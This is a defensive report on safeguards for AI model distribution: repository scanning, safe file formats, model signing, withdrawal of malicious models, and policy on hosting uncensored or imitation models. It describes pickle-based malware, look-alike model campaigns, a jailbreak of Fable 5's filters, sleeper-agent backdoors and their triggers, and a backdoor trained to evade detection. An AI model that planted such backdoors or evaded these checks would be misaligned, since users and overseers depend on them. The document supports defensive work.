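# Safeguards that reduce AI harm whether or not a model is released: repositories, provenance, incident response, sector protections and redress

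## Release choices and what can be controlled after them

An AI developer can keep a model to itself, sell access to it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. Much of the debate about AI risk concerns which of these release options is right for a powerful model. Other measures reduce harm whichever option the developer chooses. Model repositories, which store and distribute model files, can screen what they host. Camera makers and software firms can attach records of origin to pictures. Authorities can gather reports of AI incidents and help contain them. Laboratories and network operators can better protect what attackers target, and people who have been harmed can seek removal, correction or money.

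These outside measures are safeguards. Developers often use the same word for the refusals they train into a model, or for the filters and account bans they put around it. Those are built-in protections, and how long they last depends heavily on the release regime, the rules and choices that determine who can use a model and in what form.

### What the weights are

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. During training, software adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its outputs improve. The finished weights hold what the model has learned and are stored as a set of very large files.

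Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the model's weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. Control over a model therefore depends mostly on control over its weights.

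An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but most developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta has done with its Llama models.

### Four release options

The most closed option is to keep a model for internal use, as Google did with Flamingo. Such a model runs only on machines the developer controls, so the developer can log what it does, retrain it or delete it. The main way to lose that control is theft of the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, though AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

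With limited access, the developer lets only a chosen group use the model. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. In September, it put Fable 5.1 on general release but still limited Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). It matters a lot whether partners get a copy of the model or only a connection to it, because those with only a connection have no file to leak. Meta's Llama leaked online one week after Meta made it available to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

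The public can use a hosted model only through a service that the developer or a contractor runs. Users type into a chat page, or their software sends requests through an API, which lets one program call another. The developer can watch the traffic, limit its volume, screen both requests and answers, close accounts, change the model for everybody at once, or switch it off. Users do find ways around filters (jailbreaks), but the developer can respond when that happens.

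Anthropic could recall Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 only because the weights had stayed on servers it controlled. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two shared one underlying model, with much stronger filters on Fable 5, the public version. Three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either because it had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's filters and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models. It reopened Fable 5 on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product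 used by hundreds of millions of people.

Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, while keeping the weights private. This allows more misuse than a plain API does, but the provider can still monitor customers and revoke their access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats this kind of access as a stage between a hosted service and public weights. The company runs such a service and publishes its own open-weight models.

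A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what is lost. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot see what they ask it, check who they are or close their accounts. Filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, and users can delete any that are supplied with the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it or recall existing copies. A repository can take down its own copy, which deters many casual users but does little to stop a determined one.

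Refusal training is part of the released weights, but it is easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid it, and others in which as few as ten unrelated examples broke methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Once one capable team has removed the protections and uploaded the result as a derivative model (a model made by changing another), other users can download it without needing the skill to make those changes themselves.

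Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its remaining control comes mostly from what it did beforehand. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data withstands later tampering better than fixes added after training, though a user can still supply the missing information. The developer can also test the worst case before release. Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, found them comparable to open-weight models already available, and published the weights because it judged the added harm, or marginal risk, to be small.

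Supporters and critics of open weights agree that developers lose control of a model once its weights are released. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter opposing prohibition, accepts that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. This loss of control matters for strong models as well as weak ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. A UK government estimate put such models only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

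A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo that. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights last. At any stage before publishing the weights, it could have stopped or gone back.

### Release and practical access

Public weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them, so *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, which makes part of a system available, from access, which is whether a particular person can use it. It divides access into resourcing (whether the person can afford the hardware or fees), technical usability (whether they can operate the system with the skills and tools they have) and utility (whether it does what they need, for instance in their language).

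The hardware needed to run a large model can be expensive. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip for AI, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone require eleven chips, and the working memory for a long conversation requires a twelfth. At roughly $25,000 a chip in early 2025, twelve chips cost about $300,000, before servers and electricity. Rounding each weight to a single byte reduced the minimum to eight chips and about $200,000, with some possible loss of quality. Inkling is larger, with 975 billion weights. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) reported that it uses only about 41 billion of them on an average prompt. This saves computation, but the other weights normally have to be held in memory too.

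These figures overstate the cost barrier, because most people can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. Developers also publish small models trained to imitate large ones, and some of those run on a personal computer. Users may not need technical skill either, because somebody else may do that work for them. Deepfake apps, for example, put a simple interface on an image model, and minors have been among both the users of these apps and the victims of the sexual images they produce. For the same reason, a hosted model with a free chat page may be within reach of far more people than a huge open-weight one.

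Access through an outside host also restores some control. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, notes that a company running an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor and ban them much as the original developer could have. To judge how soon a newly published model will cause problems for a bank or a school, it helps to know what the model costs to run and who has built an app on it, neither of which can be reliably inferred from its licence.

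### From development to impact

Release and access together determine how far a capability spreads. This spread, or diffusion, is the second of five steps that Bernardi and colleagues trace from an AI system to the damage it does: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is a phishing attack. A developer trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal emails (development), and the model becomes available to a criminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to write fraudulent emails tailored to particular employees of an arms manufacturer, a technique called spear phishing (use). One of the emails works, and the criminal gains access to the company's confidential files (initial harm). A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

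Release decisions and built-in protections act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues focus on what they call adaptation, which takes as given what models can do and who has them, and reduces harm at later steps. They compare it to building for a warmer climate, as distinct from cutting emissions. The idea has since gained support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes societal resilience a fourth area of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control.

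Adaptation comes in three kinds, according to the step it affects.

Avoidance reduces the harmful use itself by making it harder or less worthwhile. The arms manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, so that the criminal struggles to contact them. A credible threat of prosecution also reduces harmful use, by deterring the criminal from trying.

Defence means preventing the emails from succeeding if they are sent anyway. The company can train its employees to spot phishing and install software that warns them of suspect messages. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a handful of people, each of whom needs a colleague's approval to open them.

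Remedies limit the harm after a criminal has broken in. False documents planted among the real ones make the stolen material less useful to a buyer. Blueprints are often hard to use without the know-how of the people who drew them up, so a government can also reduce those people's incentives to work for a foreign state.

The labels depend on which step a measure affects, regardless of when it is set up. The company's false documents count as remedy even though it has to plant them before the break-in. Punishment comes after the crime but counts as avoidance because the prospect of it deters people. Analysts also have some choice over which event to treat as the initial harm. A security team might choose unauthorised access, then work backwards to the uses that could lead to it (phishing, a bribed insider) and forwards to its impacts. Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help people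 think of measures, and they make no claim about the merits of their examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm.

### Where the safeguards act

Bernardi and colleagues classify content provenance (evidence of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed) and information-sharing networks as defence, and compensation as remedy. The other classifications below follow from their definitions.

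| Safeguard | Kind | Example | Effect of the release regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository controls | Avoidance, defence | Removing a model built to make sexual images of real people; blocking a file that hides malicious code | Large: they matter most for models that people download |
| Provenance | Defence | A signed record of which camera took a photo | None for the camera's record; large for a mark that the AI developer adds |
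| Incident response | Defence, remedy | Warning other likely targets; restoring a damaged service | Moderate: only a host has usage logs and an off switch |
| Sector protections | All three | Screening DNA orders; phishing warnings; offline backups | Small |
| Redress | Remedy | Taking down an intimate image; paying compensation | Moderate: responsibility is harder to settle when someone has altered an open-weight model |

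Repository controls are partly a diffusion measure, because taking a model down changes who can get it. But the repository can do this after the developer has made its release decision, and without the developer's help.

As the last column suggests, whether a safeguard works under any release regime is a matter of degree. The clearest example is the watermark, a signal placed in the content that software can detect. A developer that hosts its image model can add one to every picture before the user sees it, and Bernardi and colleagues list watermarking, under diffusion, among the measures that API-only release makes possible. Someone running an open-weight model can skip that step. If the developer has instead trained the watermark into the weights, further training can remove it, as Tse and colleagues point out. A signed record from a news photographer's camera works however the model is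 released, because it authenticates the genuine picture and needs no cooperation from whoever made the fake.

Screening by DNA manufacturers also depends little on how a model is released, because the company examines the ordered sequence and need not know which model, if any, helped design it. Incident response depends partly on the release choice. A hospital can restore its records from backups whatever software the attacker used, but investigators who want to know what the attacker asked the model will learn much more if a company hosted it and kept the logs. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study and counter jailbreaks. If a model runs on the attacker's own computer, the developer has no such record.

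## Keeping malicious files out of a model repository

Developers usually publish open-weight models through a model repository. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than 1.8 million models by July 2025, and anyone with an account can upload one. Some people use it to spread malware to users who download the files. The model used as bait may itself be harmless, or a copy of someone else's.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can tamper with either the code that comes with a model or the model's weights. Harmful code is ordinary malware, which security software can look for. To tamper with the weights, the attacker trains the model to behave normally until a secret trigger appears in its input, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure software. Malware scanners cannot detect this hidden behaviour, called a backdoor,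 because they look for dangerous commands and a backdoor consists only of slightly different numbers in the weights.

### How a model file can run code

Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in tool called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python carries out when somebody loads the file. These instructions can import and call functions, and might, for example, call the one that reads a model's weights. A malicious file can use them to call the function that runs operating-system commands. Those commands run with all the user's own permissions, before the user has asked the model anything. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious models on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

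Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, contains no instructions for the loading program to run. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and it never looks up or calls a function that the file names. To run code through the file, an attacker would need a bug in the loading program. Independent auditors have examined the format for security.

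Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 45% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle files. The big language models now mostly come in safer formats, but some people who fine-tune them upload an extra pickle file that records their training settings.

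### Accepting an upload and isolating it

Before scanning an upload, the operator should tie it to an account, compute a hash of every file (a short code that changes if the file does) and keep the original, so that it can later tell exactly which version a user received. It should also treat the upload as hostile, because opening a malicious file just to inspect it can compromise the machine doing the inspection. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), an update from a security company that scans Hugging Face's files, lists archives that write to parts of the disk where they don't belong when software unpacks them.

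For this reason the operator should unpack, scan and convert files on machines that hold no passwords, cannot reach the rest of its systems and are deleted after each job. Attackers also target repositories themselves, as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

Isolation also makes it possible to load the model and watch what it does, which is a more revealing test. In *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026), Ali describes doing this with a small file on Hugging Face whose name suggested a harmless experiment. When loaded, it ran shell commands, collected the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and connected to outside servers. Some malware evades this test by checking whether it is running on a virtual machine and doing nothing harmful if it is.

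### Scanning

A typical scanner reads a pickle file without loading it and compares the functions it calls with a denylist of dangerous ones. A restricted loader loads the file but blocks any function that is not on an allowlist. Kellas and colleagues compared both approaches on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
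|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file and applies a denylist | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for certain actions | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Applies one fixed allowlist | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Applies an allowlist fitted to each software library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

Denylists miss some malicious files because nobody can list every function an attacker might misuse. ModelTracer did worst on malicious files because it checked for only a few kinds of action and ignored file reads and writes. The allowlists stopped every malicious model but also rejected many harmless ones.

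PyTorch, a widely used AI library, now uses its weights-only loader by default. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% of them contained at least one model that this loader would not load. Some library developers get around this by turning the loader off in their own code, which leaves their users with only the scanners for protection.

PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, is designed to avoid this. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies the functions a benign model from that library would need, and permits only those. It slowed loading by under 3% on average, but five of the 16 libraries needed some manual editing first. An attacker might still be able to combine permitted functions to cause harm, though no one had yet seen such an attack.

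Scanners also fail when a file is packaged in a way they don't expect. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models, found by researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs, that none of the repository's scanners had marked as unsafe. An operator can reduce this risk by treating any file its scanner cannot fully read as having failed the scan. It should also rescan old files whenever the scanner improves. Protect AI added four new types of detection in the first six months of its work with Hugging Face, so models that passed before then had gone through fewer checks.

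### What an alert is worth

Even a very good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. If a repository held 2 million models, 200 of them malicious, a scanner that detected 99% of malicious models and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would flag 198 malicious models and about 20,000 harmless ones.

The scanner catches 198 of the 200 malicious models. It also flags 1% of the 1,999,800 harmless models, or 19,998. Of the 20,196 alerts, just under 1% are real.

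The operator can't safely delete models on the basis of a single alert, because it would remove about a hundred honest models for each malicious one. It also can't easily have people check every alert. At 15 minutes each, the hypothetical backlog would take one person about 5,000 hours, or close to three years of full-time work, and reviewers who almost never find anything stop looking carefully.

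A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the operator runs every flagged model through another scanner with the same error rates. About 196 malicious models and 200 harmless ones remain flagged, so roughly half the alerts are real, and 400 cases are few enough for human reviewers to check. Two scanners with similar denylists would not achieve this, because they would tend to flag the same harmless models. A better second test is to load the flagged file in isolation and watch what it does.

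Cutting false alarms at the source has a similar effect. JFrog, a software security company, advertises that its method eliminates 96% of the false positives from existing scanners on Hugging Face. If that held for the hypothetical repository and the scanner still caught as many malicious files, about 800 false alarms would remain alongside the 198 real ones, so about one alert in five would be genuine. JFrog is describing its own product, so a buyer should test the claim on files already known to be safe or malicious.

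It makes sense for reviewers to start with files that contact outside servers when loaded, then move to files that call functions their library doesn't need. Publishers also need a way to appeal. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes a public database that lists Hugging Face models as safe, unsafe or suspicious and lets anyone dispute a finding. Reviewers should also check a random sample of models that raised no alert, though with two missed among nearly 2 million, even a large sample will probably include neither. Planting known test files among the uploads gives a better measure of what the process misses.

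### How common malicious files are

Nobody has a reliable count of malicious models on Hugging Face. The most widely circulated figure comes from an update by Protect AI. By April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. The flagged models amount to about 1% of the versions scanned, or nearly 4% of the repositories if each is in a separate repository.

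The company did not count how many of these alerts pointed to malicious code. Its scanner deliberately flags anything that could run code, whatever the author's intent, because attackers can disguise harmful code as ordinary code. The 51,700 models will therefore include many harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues describe a language-analysis model with more than a million downloads that Hugging Face's own scanner marked as suspicious. They had to read both the model's operations and its library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

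The best count of confirmed malware comes from ClawHub, a marketplace that offers "skills" rather than models. Skills are packages of instructions and code for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited every skill on ClawHub, using an OpenClaw agent working with the researcher Oren Yomtov. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills (12%) were malicious. Yomtov checked every finding by hand, and 335 of the malicious skills seemed to belong to a single campaign.

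By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Unit 42, a threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites the security firm Bitdefender, which estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. A single prolific attacker can change such percentages a lot when a marketplace is small.

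One should not apply these rates to model repositories, because skills normally contain code or instructions to run it, so malware stands out less, and a malicious skill can access everything its agent can, including email and passwords. However, the same method of attack could be used in a model repository. The documentation for most of the malicious skills told users to install a "prerequisite" from another site, which was malware, while the uploaded files contained none. An operator that scans only for harmful code will miss this, so it should also look for documentation and scripts that direct users to download and run something from another site.

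### Storing the weights in a safe format

A repository can avoid much of the scanning problem by asking for safetensors files or by converting pickle files itself. Conversion has to happen in isolation, because it normally requires loading the pickle file, which can run malicious code. The operator should then test that the converted model gives the same outputs as the original, and make the safetensors version the default download.

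The operator should also decide what to do with old pickle files after conversion. Many publishers leave them next to the safe versions so that older software keeps working, but anyone whose software loads the pickle file gets no benefit from the conversion. Deleting these files would break some users' programs. Moving them to a separate page with a warning is less disruptive, and lets the operator see from the download counts when it can safely remove them.

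Some models need custom code that safetensors can't hold. The operator can let publishers supply this code as separate, readable files and require users to approve it before it runs. Safe weights don't protect a user who runs a harmful script from the same folder.

### Signing a model

A user cannot learn from scanning who made a model or whether someone has altered it since. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists the replacement of a model with a malicious one among the risks of sharing models openly, and explores digital signatures as a remedy. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has built a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first full version in April 2025. The tool can use several kinds of key, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a free signing service already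 used for other software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describe the process as follows.

1. The signing program computes a hash of each file in the model, including the weights, settings and vocabulary. Changing a single weight changes the hash of its file. The program puts all the hashes in one list.
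2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a work account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a public key. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, so the developer has no permanent key for a thief to steal.
3. The program uses the matching private key to sign the list of hashes. One signature therefore covers every file.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, which accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. It returns a proof that the entry is there.
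5. The developer uploads the signature, certificate and proof together with the model.
6. The repository or the user checks the signature, the identity and the log entry, then computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list.

The public log protects the developer as well as the user. A company can monitor it for signatures in its name and discover that an employee or an intruder has signed a model without permission.

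A valid signature proves that someone in control of a particular identity signed these exact files, but it gives no evidence that the model behaves safely. Google (2025) states that its guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith, and the signature will be valid. An attacker can also sign malware under their own identity.

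Sigstore suggests that repositories could sign models that their developers have not signed. This would help users confirm that a file had not changed since the repository received it, but unlike a developer's signature, it would not show who made the file.

### Publishing, and the problem of look-alikes

A published model's page should show who signed the model, what the scanners found and when they last ran. Otherwise, users tend to judge a model by its name and popularity, and attackers can fake both.

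In the spring of 2026, OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy on Hugging Face under the account Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to the real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the folder and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

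The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. In under 18 hours it collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, though HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

The script collected its commands from another website, so most of the malware was not on Hugging Face. The attacker could change the attack without touching the repository, and a scan of the uploaded files would not have found the final program. The weights contained no malware, and the attack did not rely on a flaw in a file format.

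Several simple measures would have made this attack harder. The operator can compare each new model's name and description with those of well-known publishers and hold close matches for review. It can keep new accounts off the trending list until a person has looked at them, and discount likes from accounts that seem automated, which would have left the fake with about ten. Rules about what a repository will host are of little use here, since the fake was presented as an acceptable model.

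### Verifying a download

Users should first find the model through a link on the developer's own website and get the expected signer's identity from that site. The verification tool checks the signature against whatever identity the user enters, so someone who copies the identity from a fake page will get a successful check of a fake model.

The tool then checks that the signature is valid and recomputes the hashes, as the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* explains. If either check fails, the user should not load the model to see whether it works. The failure may only mean an incomplete download, which the user can check safely by downloading the model again.

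After that, the user should choose the safetensors version, keep PyTorch's restricted loader on for any pickle file, and read any script before running it. A company can do all this once for its staff by keeping an internal store of approved models and blocking direct downloads. It should record each model's hash as well as its name, because a publisher can replace the files without changing the name.

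### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A model can pass all these checks and still have a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, which the tester would have to guess. Further training may not remove the backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to have backdoors, making them "sleeper agents", and found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

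Microsoft has developed a way to search for a backdoor's trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works because language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models are especially prone to repeat the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings and looks for strings that recur in the output.

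The scanner then places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a real trigger: the model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and that output differs sharply from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

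Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results for such a hard problem, but they don't yet show that the method would work across a whole repository. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18, and a rate of 1% overwhelmed the hypothetical repository above with false alarms. The last step also used a different test for each kind of backdoor, one for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so other kinds would need their own tests. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss some types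 of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, which finds text related to a backdoor's trigger. For a model triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

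*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly that change affects each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Since all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, Khilar compares the scores with those from a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

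The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then defeated it by training the model to keep the score that reveals a backdoor low, as an attacker who knows the method could do. In those tests, the method found nothing, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also needs the original model and several clean versions for comparison, which a repository will not always have. Detection may be harder in large models. Khilar cites a related technique that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only a little better than chance at 7 billion.

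There may be no complete solution. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who can directly set the weights of certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Khilar points out that these proofs do not cover an attacker who has to plant the backdoor by training on poisoned examples, and there is an argument that backdoors planted this way can always be recovered. Until that is settled, a clean result from a backdoor scanner is weak evidence of safety. For an important system, it is wiser to rely on knowing who trained the model and to monitor its behavior in use.

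### Withdrawing a malicious model

When the operator confirms that a model is malicious, it should block downloads immediately, not just add a warning label. The model that Ali reported on May 5, 2026, already carried an unsafe flag on Hugging Face, but anyone could still download it.

The operator should next look for related uploads. HiddenLayer traced some of the accounts that promoted the fake Privacy Filter to another user, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on April 24, almost two weeks earlier. Searching all files for that script's web address could have linked the repositories as soon as anyone recognised one as malicious.

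Copies will remain on users' computers and in company stores, and their signatures will still be valid, because Sigstore designed them to outlast the certificate. The operator therefore needs to publish the hashes of withdrawn files in a list that software can check automatically, and to notify the accounts that downloaded them. Koi's tool for ClawHub similarly checks skills against a list of known malicious ones before installation, and can also check skills already installed.

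Deleting the model doesn't help people who have already run the malware. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter's script on Windows to disconnect the computer, avoid logging in to anything from it, and then erase it and reinstall the system. They also needed to change every password stored on it, move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on a different device, and end all open browser sessions, since a stolen session can let an attacker in without a password.

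## Deciding which models a repository hosts and removing them

A model file can be safe to open and still be made for harm. Two kinds of harmful model are especially common on public repositories: image models built to imitate a particular person, usually a woman, and language models whose refusal training someone has removed. People use many of the image models to make sexual pictures of the person without her consent. A repository may reasonably treat the two kinds differently, because an imitation model has an identifiable victim, while a language model that rarely refuses may help a criminal but is also useful to security researchers.

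### How many there are

Most models that imitate people are adapters, small files that change what a larger image model produces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted every model tagged "Celebrity" by its creator on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. It found 34,439, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Not everyone imitated was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Making an adapter took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

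Tags depend on what creators choose to disclose, so Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 models from two popular families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of them imitated real people, and 96% of those imitated women. Civitai hosted more than 1,800 of these and Hugging Face just under 200. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures, so the study shows what people shared and downloaded but not what they made with it. Creators tagged only 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but they had a reason to leave such tags off because Civitai banned sexual images of real people.

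*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports a similar total using a different marker, the flag in Civitai's own records for adapters that imitate a real person. The flag appeared on 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters, or 15%.

The most recent count of language models with their refusals removed is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for telltale keywords and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. It identified 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

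Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face by following the links between models. They tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored, which suggests that fewer than about 4% of the total are misclassified. The total is close to the 11,635 originals and copies that 10a Labs found, but Lin and colleagues included models that never had refusal training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had more than 19 million downloads. The 10a Labs figure is therefore the better guide to how often people deliberately remove protections.

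### What a host can do

The most permissive choice is to host these models like any others. Researchers can then freely study real examples. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a 2026 study of how easily people can remove refusals from recent models, evaluated several derivative models that others had already published. But people who intend harm can download the models too. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended these models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

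A host can instead require uploaders to document a model's purpose, its source and what they changed. This takes an honest researcher a few minutes and gives the host a clear reason to act when the documentation is missing or false. Because a statement of purpose is easy to invent, Hawkins and colleagues suggest also requiring evidence of consent before hosting models that depict people. This would exclude some legitimate satire, since politicians are unlikely to consent to it. It also wouldn't affect copies already in circulation.

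Restricting access to approved users works only if someone decides whom to approve. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) released five of its modified models behind a Hugging Face form that approves everyone automatically. The form records who requested access, which may deter some people and would help an investigator, but according to the study it does not limit who can obtain the weights. Human review does limit this, but it takes staff time, delays research and tends to exclude people without a university or company behind them. Even with review, a single approved user can leak the weights, as happened with Llama.

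Hiding a model from search keeps existing links working, so other researchers can still check published results. Fewer people will come across the model, but anyone with the link can still access it. Hiding it may also weaken moderation. Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face relies on users to report models that break its rules, and users are less likely to report a model they can't find through search.

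Removing a model has the greatest effect on the host's own site, but it also harms research the most, because nobody can repeat an experiment that used the model. The host can reduce that harm by keeping a private copy for vetted researchers, unless possessing the model is a crime. Removal does not affect copies people have already downloaded, so it works best before the first download. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children on the site.

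For an adapter that imitates a private person without consent, removal seems the right default, because few researchers need the working file and every obstacle to obtaining it helps the victim. Language models with refusals removed are a harder case. If similar models are widely available, removing one more achieves little and deprives researchers of a test case. A host has more reason to restrict the first such version of an unusually capable model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used similar reasoning. The five models behind the form came from the only original model for which it had found no public version without refusals.

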